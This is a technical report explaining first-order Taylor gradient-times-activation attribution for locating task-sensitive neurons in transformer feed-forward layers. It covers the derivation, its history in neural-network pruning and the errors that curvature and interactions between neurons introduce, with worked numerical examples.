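# First-order Taylor gradient attribution for locating task-sensitive neurons in transformer feed-forward layers

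## Feed-forward neurons and what it means for one to matter to a task

First-order Taylor gradient attribution ranks the neurons in a language model by how much the model's performance on a chosen task depends on them. For each neuron, it multiplies the neuron's output by the slope of the model's error with respect to that output. The size of the product estimates how much the error would change if the neuron's output dropped to zero. This report covers the method's use in the feed-forward layers of transformers, the network design behind most current large language models. Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, used it on two open models, Llama-2-7b and Bloom-7b1, to pick out neurons for twelve datasets ranging from sentiment classification to summarisation. Researchers use lists of such neurons to study what different tasks share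 inside a model and to choose which parts to retrain.

### The transformer block and its residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. In each block, attention updates the vector at each position using the vectors at other positions. The feed-forward layer, also called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then processes each vector separately.

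Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds something to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update at block $i$ as

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the attention output, $m^{(i)}$ is the feed-forward output and $r^{(i)}$ is the residual stream, the running sum of everything the components have contributed so far. After the last block the model converts the final sum into one score per vocabulary item, and then into probabilities. (Most models also rescale the vector before each part takes it in, a step that simplified equations usually leave out.)

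Every contribution is added to a sum, so one can ask what the model would do without a particular contribution. The answer is rarely obvious from that contribution alone, because all later blocks compute their own contributions from the sum.

### The feed-forward layer in two forms

The original layer, from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them:

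$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\; xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

Here $x$ is the vector at one token position. The matrix $W_1$ expands it from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original model. The function $\max(0,\cdot)$, known as ReLU, turns negative numbers into zeros, and $W_2$ brings the result back to 512 numbers. Each layer has its own matrices and applies the same ones at every position. Later models often replaced ReLU with a smoother function such as GELU and dropped the bias terms $b_1$ and $b_2$.

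Llama models use a gated version that Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, introduced under the name SwiGLU:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \big(\mathrm{Swish}(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{down}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and $\mathrm{Swish}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, also called SiLU. So the layer expands $x$ twice, applies Swish to one of the results, and multiplies the two together before projecting back down. The third matrix adds parameters, so Shazeer cut the width of the hidden vector to two-thirds to compensate. At equal size, log-perplexity on held-out text (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better) was 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.677 with ReLU. Shazeer had no explanation for the gain and attributed it to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3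 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU, and according to *Prox* (2026) it is still the most widely adopted gated variant.

### Neurons and activations

Both forms produce a hidden vector $h$ just before the last matrix. In the two-matrix layer, $h = f(xW_1 + b_1)$, where $f$ is the nonlinear function; in the gated layer, $h = \mathrm{Swish}(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{up}}$. A neuron is one coordinate of $h$, and its activation $h_j$ is the number in that coordinate at one token position, so each neuron has a hundred activations on a text of a hundred tokens. A model with 16 layers and a hidden width of 4,096, which is modest by current standards, has 65,536 neurons.

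Multiplying $h$ by the last matrix amounts to a weighted sum. Leaving out the bias,

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_j h_j\, w_j$$

where $w_j$ is the $j$-th row of $W_2$ (or of $W_{\text{down}}$), the neuron's output weights. The vector $w_j$ stays fixed after training and only the number in front of it varies with the text. If $w_j = (1, -2)$ and the activation is 3, the neuron adds $(3, -6)$ to the residual stream. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, use this decomposition for the gated layer and treat each term as one neuron's contribution. A gated neuron does have more weights behind it. As Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *From Neurons to Semantics*, describe it, each neuron corresponds to a row in the input layer, a row in the gate layer and a column in the output layer (their matrices multiply from the other side, so their columns are the rows above).

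Gating also changes the range of activations. ReLU never outputs a negative number and often outputs exactly zero, in which case the neuron contributes nothing at that position. In a gated layer, the second factor can have either sign, so activations can be large and positive or large and negative. They are seldom exactly zero, so almost every neuron contributes at least a little to every token.

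Papers define "neuron" differently, which can mislead readers. Leng and Xiong define it as a column of $W_1$ or $W_2$. A column of $W_1$ holds the input weights of one hidden coordinate, which fits the definition above, but a column of $W_2$, in their notation, produces one coordinate of the layer's *output* instead. Their scoring formula refers only to the output of the $j$-th neuron, which most naturally means $h_j$. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines a neuron more broadly, as any row or column of any parameter matrix.

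Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that could carry subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, and found that sets of hidden activations were about a hundred times smaller than sets of output coordinates. They suspect this is because the nonlinear function acts on each hidden coordinate separately, which makes training more likely to align meaningful quantities with those coordinates. Nothing similar applies to the output. Many researchers have nonetheless abandoned single neurons in favour of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to re-express a model's internal vectors as a larger set of features, few of them active at once. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on a standard benchmark and found similar scores, with the autoencoders slightly ahead on some measures.

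### Task loss and its gradient

To say that a neuron matters to a task, one needs a number for how well the model does the task. The usual choice is the cross-entropy on the answer tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is now the whole prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the correct answer and $p$ is the probability the model gives it. If the answer is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22. At a probability of 0.4 the loss is 0.92. Averaging over the examples of a dataset gives the task loss. Restricting the sum to the answer is a real decision, since a loss that also covered the question would reward neurons that help predict how people word questions.

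The gradient of the loss with respect to an activation, $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial h_j$, is the rate at which the loss changes as the activation changes. If the gradient is −0.05, raising the activation by 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.005. This figure is approximate because a gradient is exact only for vanishingly small changes.

Backpropagation is the procedure that computes gradients. The model first runs forwards, storing its intermediate values. The procedure then starts from the loss and works back through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to obtain each layer's gradients from those of the layer after it. One such backward pass yields the gradient for every activation in the model at every token position. For a feed-forward neuron the last step is short:

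$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial h_j} = g \cdot w_j$$

where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output at that position, with all the effects on later blocks already included. A neuron has a large gradient when its output weights point in a direction to which the loss is sensitive.

### Ablation, and the quantity to estimate

Ablation means fixing a neuron's activation at a chosen value, running the rest of the model as usual, and measuring what changes. Zero ablation fixes the activation at zero, which removes the term $h_j w_j$ from the sum. Setting the neuron's weights to zero has the same effect in a layer without biases, and Leng and Xiong treat the two operations as interchangeable. Mean ablation fixes the activation at its average over some dataset.

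Zero ablation and mean ablation can disagree badly. If a neuron's activation stays between 2.9 and 3.1 whatever the text, zero ablation removes a contribution of about $3w_j$ that later layers have received on every input since training, and the loss may jump. Mean ablation leaves that constant in place and removes only the small variation around it, so the loss hardly moves. Zero ablation therefore measures how much the model depends on the neuron's whole contribution, while mean ablation measures how much it depends on what the neuron conveys about the particular input. Arora and colleagues rely mainly on mean ablation and note that zeroing, though simpler, may push activations outside the model's normal range.

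The Taylor method takes zero as its reference. The quantity it estimates is

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_j = \mathcal{L}(h_j = 0) - \mathcal{L}(h_j)$$

the change in task loss when one neuron goes to zero and all else follows from that. A positive value means that removal hurts. Leng and Xiong rank neurons by the absolute value, so a neuron whose removal *improves* the task can also come out near the top. Measuring $\Delta\mathcal{L}_j$ directly takes a fresh run of the model for every neuron, and the Taylor score replaces those runs with activation times gradient.

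### Why researchers look in the feed-forward layers

Attention components could be ranked too, but the focus on feed-forward neurons goes back to a few papers from the end of 2020 to 2022. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out that these layers hold two-thirds of a transformer's parameters and proposed treating each neuron as an entry in a memory. The neuron's input weights are a key, its activation measures how well the current text matches the key, and its output weights are the value the layer adds to its output. They took 160 neurons from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 pieces of text that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, such as text that ends in a time range or text about television shows. In the follow-up *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build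 Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) found that many output-weight vectors each raise the probability of a recognisable group of words.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons tied to facts rather than patterns in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. Using a gradient-based score on BERT, an early language model from Google, they found about four neurons per fact. Zeroing these neurons cut the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, while zeroing control neurons chosen only by the size of their activation cut it by 1.5%. A neuron can therefore be strongly active without the answer depending on it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) scrambled the subject's name in 1,000 factual prompts and restored one internal state at a time. At the last token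 of the name, restoring a feed-forward output in the middle layers recovered up to 6.6 percentage points of the correct answer's probability, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Researchers disagree about how much of this amounts to storing facts. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied Dai and colleagues' procedure to grammar and found one neuron in BERT for singular "this" and "that" and another for plural "these" and "those". They call the fact-storage account "at best, an oversimplification" and argue that the layers hold patterns of token use. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes the evidence for factual storage as strong, while the survey *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) presents that hypothesis alongside a rival one in which attention matters more.

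The Taylor score assumes only that removing a neuron can change the loss, so it doesn't depend on which side is right. But the dispute affects how to interpret a high score. A neuron that scores highly on a geography quiz might encode a fact about Dublin, or it might help with the grammar of any short answer.

### Task-sensitive and task-specific neurons

That ambiguity calls for two terms. A task-sensitive neuron has a high score on a task's data, whatever it does elsewhere. A task-specific neuron is one whose removal demonstrably harms one task clearly more than others. Suppose zeroing neuron A raises the loss by 0.30 on translation, arithmetic and sentiment classification, while zeroing neuron B raises it by 0.20 on translation and 0.01 on the other two. Both are sensitive to translation, but only B is specific to it. A ranking based only on translation data would put A first and would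 not show that A matters just as much to the other tasks.

Papers often use "specific" to mean "sensitive". Leng and Xiong refer to "task-sensitive neurons" in their abstract, but in their method section they call any neuron in the top $k$% of scores on a task "task-specific", and in their main experiments $k$ is 10. Twelve lists that each contain a tenth of a model's neurons must overlap, so some neurons are "specific" to more than one dataset. Dai and colleagues were more careful. They kept only neurons that scored highly across many differently worded prompts for the same fact, to filter out those that respond to wording or syntax. They then checked the overlap and found that facts about different relations shared 0.09 neurons on average, compared with 1.92 when they selected neurons by activation size.

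Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish neurons that matter in all six languages they tested from "exclusive" neurons. Their definition of "exclusive" is also looser than the word suggests, because from the neurons that matter for a language, the formula excludes only those that matter for all six. A neuron important to French, German, English, Chinese and Thai but not to Swahili therefore counts as exclusive to each of those five languages.

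## How removing a neuron becomes gradient times activation

The Taylor score avoids a separate run for every neuron by approximating the loss as a linear function of each neuron's activation. The forward pass gives the current activation and loss, and the backward pass gives the slope. Extending the line to zero activation then gives an estimate of the loss with the neuron removed.

### The derivation

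Take one neuron at one token position. Let $a$ be its actual activation, and let $\mathcal{L}(x)$ be the task loss when one sets that activation to $x$ and lets the rest of the model respond. The target is still the loss change on removal,

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}(0) - \mathcal{L}(a)$$

A Taylor expansion approximates a function from its value and derivatives at one chosen point. Around the actual activation, it is

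$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathcal{L}(a) + (x-a)\,\mathcal{L}'(a) + R(x)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}'(a)$ is $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial a$, the gradient that backpropagation computes, and the remainder $R(x)$ is whatever the straight line misses. Setting $x = 0$ turns $x - a$ into $-a$:

$$\mathcal{L}(0) = \mathcal{L}(a) - a\,\mathcal{L}'(a) + R(0)$$

Subtracting $\mathcal{L}(a)$ from both sides leaves

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} = -a\,\mathcal{L}'(a) + R(0)$$

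The remainder equals $\tfrac{1}{2}a^2\mathcal{L}''(\xi)$ for some $\xi$ between 0 and $a$, so it is small only if the loss curves little over that stretch. The method drops it regardless. Taking absolute values then gives the Taylor score:

$$|\Delta\mathcal{L}| \approx \left|\,a\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial a}\,\right|$$

Since the gradient is $g \cdot w_j$, multiplying it by the activation $a$ gives $g \cdot (a\,w_j)$. A neuron therefore scores highly when its contribution to the residual stream, $a\,w_j$, is large in a direction to which the loss is sensitive.

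### Around which point?

Several papers' descriptions of the expansion don't match their formulas. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, place the Taylor polynomial "near $h_i = 0$". Xie, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Importance-based Neuron Allocation for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, use similar words, and Leng and Xiong write in their appendix that they expand at zero.

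An expansion around zero would be $\mathcal{L}(a) \approx \mathcal{L}(0) + a\,\mathcal{L}'(0)$. It needs $\mathcal{L}'(0)$, the gradient when the neuron is already off. Computing that gradient requires a separate forward and backward pass for each neuron, which takes more computation than ablating the neuron and measuring the loss. Ordinary backpropagation gives the gradient at $a$, so the consistent reading is an expansion around the actual activation, evaluated at zero.

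The slopes at the activation $a$ and at zero can differ a lot. Suppose $\mathcal{L}(x) = 0.1x^2$ plus a constant, and $a = 2$. Zeroing the neuron lowers the loss by 0.4. The slope at 2 is 0.4, so the usual formula predicts a drop of 0.8. The slope at zero is 0, so an expansion around zero predicts no change. Describing the formula as an expansion around zero doesn't affect the scores as long as the code multiplies the activation by the backpropagated gradient, but a reader who took the description literally would implement a different formula.

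### Three neurons

The table applies the formula to three made-up neurons.

| Neuron | Activation | Gradient | Predicted loss change on removal | Taylor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | −0.03 | +0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0 | any value | 0 | 0 |

A higher activation lowers the loss for neuron 1 and raises it for neuron 2, so removing neuron 1 should raise the loss and removing neuron 2 should lower it. Their scores are nearly equal even though their activations differ by a factor of 20, because the neuron with the smaller activation has a gradient that is larger by almost the same factor. The estimate is exact only for neuron 3, whose activation is already zero, so removing it changes nothing. A large gradient for neuron 3 would mean that switching it *on* would matter, but the score covers only removal. In a gated layer the activation can be negative, which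 flips the sign of the predicted change. For example, an activation of −2.0 with a gradient of −0.03 gives a predicted drop in loss of 0.06.

The absolute value ranks neurons 1 and 2 together, although one helps the task and the other hinders it. Molchanov and colleagues chose it for an empirical reason. They wanted to prune an image network by deleting the parts it needed least, so they measured how removing each of its 4,224 feature maps (the convolutional counterparts of neurons) changed the loss. Deleting maps in order of the smallest *absolute* change preserved accuracy better than starting with those whose removal lowered the loss most. They suggest that large changes in either direction accumulate and destabilise the network. This is a good argument for using the absolute value in pruning, but a weaker one for using it to find the neurons that perform a task, because the sign distinguishes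 helpful neurons from harmful ones and keeping it takes no extra computation.

### The same number from a multiplier or from the weights

Attach a multiplier $m$ to the neuron, so that it outputs $m\,a$ instead of $a$. At $m = 1$ the model is unchanged, and at $m = 0$ the neuron is gone. By the chain rule,

$$\left.\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial m}\right|_{m=1} = a\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial a}$$

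The multiplier stays at 1 and doesn't need to be in the code. It is useful because it also works for any component that can be switched off, such as a whole attention head, whose output is a vector rather than a single number.

The score also equals a sum over the neuron's outgoing weights. The neuron adds $a\,w_{jk}$ to coordinate $k$ of the layer's output, so the gradient for that weight is $a\,g_k$. Multiplying each weight by its own gradient and adding up gives

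$$\sum_k w_{jk}\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial w_{jk}} = a \sum_k g_k\, w_{jk} = a\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial a}$$

Suppose a neuron has output weights $(1, -2)$ and activation 3, and $g = (0.02,\, 0.03)$. The gradient with respect to the activation is $0.02 - 0.06 = -0.04$, and multiplying this by the activation gives $-0.12$. The weight gradients are $(0.06,\, 0.09)$, and multiplying each weight by its gradient and adding the results also gives $0.06 - 0.18 = -0.12$. In a longer text, each weight's gradient is a sum over all token positions, so the weight calculation gives the sum of the neuron's gradient-times-activation products over the text.

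The score can also be computed from a neuron's incoming weights and bias if the activation function satisfies $\phi(x) = \phi'(x)\,x$. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka et al., 2020) proves that, under this condition, the sum of gradient times weight over a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias equals the sum over its outgoing weights. ReLU satisfies the condition, but GELU and Swish do not, so the theorem doesn't apply to most current language models. In a SwiGLU layer, however, the activation is linear in the weights of $W_{\text{up}}$, so the sum over those weights alone still gives the score, while the sum over $W_{\text{gate}}$ generally does not.

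In all of these sums, the terms must keep their signs until they have been added. Summing the absolute values or squares of the individual weight terms gives a different score, which some pruning methods use deliberately.

### From relevance to Optimal Brain Damage

The multiplier came first, at the end of the 1980s. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. To avoid removing each unit in turn, they gave each one a multiplier, called its "attentional strength", and estimated relevance as minus the derivative of the error with respect to that strength, evaluated at 1. This is the signed Taylor estimate. They deleted the units with the lowest relevance, partly to shrink networks and partly to understand them. In one test, a network learned to tell two groups of toy trains apart from seven features, of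 which only two were necessary. Their procedure cut the inputs down to a sufficient pair in all 100 repetitions, while random deletion would be expected to do so 9.5% of the time.

Mozer and Smolensky also ran into a problem that persists. One of their networks had two hidden units, one that handled a general rule and one that handled a single exception. Scoring with the ordinary squared error gave the rule unit a relevance of 0.029 and the exception unit 0.033, although the rule unit should have scored higher. The derivative of a squared error shrinks as the error shrinks, so the cases that the network had learned well contributed little to the scores, and the exception, always the last case to be learned, dominated. When they switched to the absolute error for scoring, the rule unit's relevance became 1.49 and the exception unit's became 0.17.

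Cross-entropy behaves more like the squared error here. Its gradient with respect to the correct token's logit is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. The gradient is therefore −0.5 when $p$ is 0.5 and −0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. Other things being equal, Taylor scores on a task the model has nearly mastered mostly reflect the examples where $p$ is still low.

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, soon took a different route. They scored individual weights rather than units and wrote out the expansion to second order. If $\delta u_i$ is the change in weight $u_i$, the change in error is

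$$\delta E = \sum_i g_i\,\delta u_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta u_i^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i\neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta u_i\,\delta u_j + \dots$$

where $g_i$ is now the gradient for weight $i$ and the $h_{ij}$ are second derivatives. They dropped the cross terms and everything beyond second order. They also dropped the gradient term, on the grounds that pruning takes place after training has converged, when the network sits at a minimum of the error and the gradient is zero. What remained was a saliency of $h_{ii}u_i^2/2$ for each weight. On a digit-recognition network with 2,578 parameters, the predicted error stayed close to the actual error for about the first 800 deletions, and with retraining they could delete around 60% of the parameters with almost no loss of performance.

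So *Optimal Brain Damage* discarded the very term that the Taylor score consists of.

### Is the gradient informative after training?

At convergence, the derivative of the training loss with respect to each *parameter*, averaged over the training data, is zero, but the gradient for an activation can still be nonzero on any particular token. Let $y$ be a neuron's activation times gradient on one example, summed over token positions. By the outgoing-weight formula, the average of $y$ over the training data is a weighted sum of these averaged parameter gradients. It is therefore zero at a minimum of the training loss for every neuron, including neurons whose removal would badly damage the model. A ranking by the signed average would then be pure noise.

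Molchanov and colleagues accept this and reply that the average of $|y|$ is not zero. If $y$ has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, they argue, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,|y| = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80\,\sigma$$

which is the mean of a half-normal distribution, the bell curve folded over at zero. A neuron whose products are +0.06 on half of the examples and −0.06 on the rest has a signed average of zero and an absolute average of 0.06. The argument is looser than it looks. The formula requires $y$ to follow a normal distribution, whereas the paper assumes only that the samples are independent and identically distributed, and the result is proportional to the standard deviation rather than to the variance, as the paper has it. The main point survives both corrections, because the average of $|y|$ is positive whenever $y$ varies at all.

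This leaves open why removing a neuron with a large spread should raise the loss much. If the predicted increases and decreases in loss cancel over the dataset, the first-order prediction for the dataset's loss is still no change. The 2016 paper says that the spread relates to the stability of the function around the activation, and otherwise relies on its results.

Theis, Korshunova and colleagues (2018), in *Faster gaze prediction with dense networks and Fisher pruning*, supply the missing step. They side with Le Cun and colleagues and drop the first-order term, which leaves half the second derivative of the loss with respect to the multiplier. They then use a standard fact about log-likelihood losses. When a model's probabilities match the data, the expected second derivative equals the expected *square* of the first derivative, a quantity known as the Fisher information. The first derivative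 is $y$ itself, so

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,[y^2]$$

The squared first-order products estimate the second-order term. If $y$ is normal with mean zero, the estimate equals $\sigma^2/2$, which ranks neurons in the same order as $0.80\,\sigma$. This fits Theis and colleagues' finding that their score and Molchanov's performed similarly without a penalty on the amount of computation. When they added the signed first-order term back in, pruning got worse.

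This derivation seems the better justification for averaging absolute values on data the model has already learned, but it changes how to interpret the average. For the neuron with products of ±0.06, the predicted rise in loss is 0.0018, not 0.06. The averaged Taylor score can therefore rank neurons, but it should not be used to predict how much the loss will rise. Its ranking can also differ from a ranking by predicted loss, because squaring gives more weight to a neuron with large products on a few examples than to one with small products on all of them.

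Later pruning work mostly uses the squared version. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Fast Post-Training Pruning Framework for Transformers*, put a multiplier on every attention head and feed-forward neuron in BERT, dropped the gradient term by the convergence argument, and ranked the multipliers by their average squared gradient. Combined with two steps that correct the initial choice, this removed 30–50% of the computation with less than a 1% fall in accuracy and no retraining. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, also adopted squares and the Fisher interpretation. They report that the signed version failed when they averaged gradients over a batch and summed weight times gradient over a large group of weights before squaring. The result had very little to do with the group's true importance, because the average gradients were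 approaching zero.

They also dispute another part of the *Optimal Brain Damage* picture. Training on random batches doesn't end at a true minimum, where every deletion should raise the loss or leave it unchanged, and removing some neurons lowers the loss. For example, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed each of 96 encoder attention heads from a translation model in turn. Only eight removals changed translation quality significantly, and four of those improved it.

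For large language models, a more direct reply is that the premise is false. Ma, Fang and Wang (2023) point out in *LLM-Pruner* that the gradient vanishes only on average over the training data, and people normally score language models on other data. They therefore kept the first-order term and computed it from ten short passages. After they removed 20% of LLaMA-7B's parameters without retraining, perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) rose from 12.6 to 22.3 when they scored each weight vector by its signed sum, to between 19 and 20 when they scored weights one by one, and to 27.5 when they chose at random. So the signed term carries some information, which *Optimal Brain Damage* would not have predicted, though much of it seems to cancel within a vector. However, *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) cites evidence that pruning can work better when the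 scoring data resemble the training data. If that also holds for gradient-based scores, a larger average gradient isn't necessarily a better signal.

Ma and colleagues' argument usually applies when locating neurons for a task, because the data cover one task and the model learned from much else. This is true even after fine-tuning on that task, if other tasks were in the mix. Leng and Xiong ran their deactivation tests on models fine-tuned on many tasks together, and a minimum of the combined loss requires only that the tasks' gradients cancel each other. With two equally weighted tasks, a neuron could have an average product of +0.05 on one and −0.05 on the other. To first order, removing the neuron would then help the first task and hurt the second by the same amount. If the sign is dropped, the neuron looks equally relevant to both.

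### From pruning to locating

Success at pruning is only indirect evidence that the method can find task-sensitive neurons. Pruning relies on the bottom of the ranking to identify neurons the network can do without, while task-sensitive neurons are found at the top. Activations or gradients are large there, and the linear approximation often has to extrapolate over a larger change in activation.

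Michel and colleagues scored each attention head by the average absolute derivative with respect to its multiplier, showed that the chain rule turns this into activation times gradient, and noted that it is equivalent to the 2016 criterion. They call the absolute value "crucial" because without it, examples with strongly positive and strongly negative contributions cancel out. Using this ranking, they could remove 20% of the heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT without noticeable harm. They were looking for redundant heads, whereas *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning* (2023) computes the same score separately for each task and removes the *most* important heads to see whether tasks rely on different ones. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) notes that two heads that attend to text in very different ways can receive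 similar scores, because the score depends on a head's output and not on how the head produces it. The same limit applies to neurons.

Xie and colleagues applied the gradient-times-activation score to individual neurons in translation models. They computed it for each language pair, kept the neurons with the highest average as general ones, and assigned the rest to the pairs for which they scored well. Training the divided model further raised the average BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, from 28.87 to 30.12 across eight translation directions. Ranking neurons by the size of their activations, with no gradient, gave 29.89. On a second set of twelve languages, the gradient-free ranking was slightly ahead, at 36.66 against 36.58. Most of the benefit came from dividing up the neurons, and the choice of score added little.

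In a 2025 COLING paper, Leng and Xiong took the derivation from Xie and colleagues and replaced language pairs with tasks. The criterion is also still common in pruning, its original field. *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) credits the 2016 paper with inspiring many first-order methods, and criticizes them mainly for the computation and memory that gradients require.

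In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues justified dropping the remainder partly on the grounds that ReLU, which is straight on either side of zero, encourages a small second-order term. Xie and colleagues made the same argument for a translation model with ReLU. Leng and Xiong say more generally that the higher derivatives of the activation function tend to zero. But the feed-forward layers of Llama-2-7b use SwiGLU, which is curved, so the ReLU argument applies less well to them.

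## The two assumptions behind the score

The Taylor score uses only the slope of the loss at the actual activations. For a single neuron, it leaves out any curvature in the loss between the actual activation and zero. When several neurons are set to zero together, it also leaves out how removing one changes the importance of another. Expanding the loss to second order for the whole set separates these two errors.

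### The expansion for a set of neurons

Let $S$ be the set to remove. Neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and gradient $g_i$, and $H_{ij}$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to $a_i$ and $a_j$: how fast one neuron's gradient changes as the other's activation changes. Setting every neuron in $S$ to zero changes each activation by $-a_i$, so

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}(S) \approx -\sum_{i\in S} g_i a_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S} H_{ij}\,a_i a_j$$

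The first sum adds up the signed Taylor estimates. In the double sum, the terms with $i=j$ (the diagonal of $H$) describe how the loss curves along one neuron's activation. Dropping them assumes that the loss changes linearly as each neuron's activation goes to zero. The terms with $i \neq j$ come in equal pairs, so each pair of neurons contributes $H_{ij}a_ia_j$. Dropping them assumes independence, meaning that the effect of removing several neurons is the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

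When one neuron feeds another, changing the first activation also changes the second, so the formula needs derivatives with respect to the neurons' multipliers instead of their activations. Suppose neuron 1 only drives neuron 2, whose output lowers the loss by 0.1. With multipliers $u_1$ and $u_2$ on the two neurons, the reduction in loss is $0.1\,u_1u_2$. Each neuron has a Taylor score of 0.1, but removing both raises the loss by 0.1, not 0.2. The interaction term for the pair is −0.1, which accounts for the difference. Summing scores along a chain of neurons can therefore count the same effect twice, even if the loss is linear in each neuron's multiplier separately.

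### When independence matters

The score for a single neuron doesn't need the independence assumption, although Molchanov and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, and Leng and Xiong all state it before deriving that score. The gradient doesn't hold the other neurons at their old activations when one goes to zero, though the two later papers could suggest that it does, because they write the loss as a function of that neuron's output and the set of all other neurons. For a neuron in an early block, the gradient sums over every route to the loss, including routes through later attention layers and neurons, so it already includes their response to first order.

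The assumption matters when someone adds scores or removes many neurons at once. Leng and Xiong deactivate the top 10% of neurons together. In Llama-2-7b, which has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons, that is about 35,000 neurons, which form about 620 million pairs.

Molchanov and colleagues concede that parameters depend on one another, but they point out that every gradient step in training also assumes independence. That assumption is safer in training than in ablation, because a training step moves each parameter a tiny distance, while ablation moves the activation all the way to zero. Second-order terms shrink with the square of the distance, so a step one hundredth as long has a second-order error one ten-thousandth as large.

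### Two neurons and one margin

Suppose a model chooses between two answers. The margin $m$ is the logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. The probability of the right answer is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \log(1+e^{-m})$$

Suppose the margin is $m = 6$, with two neurons each adding 3 to it. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is $-1/(1+e^{6}) = -0.00247$, so each neuron has a Taylor score of $3 \times 0.00247 = 0.0074$.

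| Neurons removed | Margin | Probability of right answer | True rise in loss | Sum of Taylor scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.998 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 3 | 0.953 | 0.046 | 0.0074 |
| Both | 0 | 0.500 | 0.691 | 0.0148 |

For one neuron, the true rise is about six times the score. The 0.039 gap comes entirely from curvature, because the loss steepens as the margin falls and the score uses only the slope at a margin of 6. For both neurons together, the true rise is 0.691, which is 47 times the sum of the scores. The scores account for 0.015 of this rise, and curvature along each neuron separately accounts for 0.077. The other 0.598 comes from interaction, the amount by which the joint effect exceeds the sum of the two true single effects.

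Adding the second-order terms would still leave the estimate far too low. Every entry of $H$ is 0.00247 here, so the two diagonal terms together add 0.022 and the interaction term adds another 0.022. The prediction rises to 0.059, less than a tenth of the true value. The expansion is useful for identifying the kinds of error, but it estimates their size poorly when the change is this large.

Removing one neuron lowers the margin by 3 and removing both lowers it by 6, so the two neurons affect the margin independently. They interact only in the last step, where the margin is converted into a loss. Whether neurons' effects add up therefore depends on what is measured, and experiments on this question use several different measures.

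### Why confident answers get small scores

At a margin of 6 the loss is nearly flat, which is called saturation. The model has more evidence than the prediction requires, so a small change in any one neuron hardly changes the loss.

Now suppose the two neurons still add 3 each to the margin, but the rest of the model subtracts 5, which leaves a margin of 1 and a probability of 0.73. Each neuron's Taylor score is now 0.81, about 109 times its previous value, although the neuron contributes the same amount to the margin. The estimates are also closer to the actual increases in loss. Removing one neuron raises the loss by 1.81, a little over twice its score, and removing both raises it by 4.69, about three times the sum of their scores.

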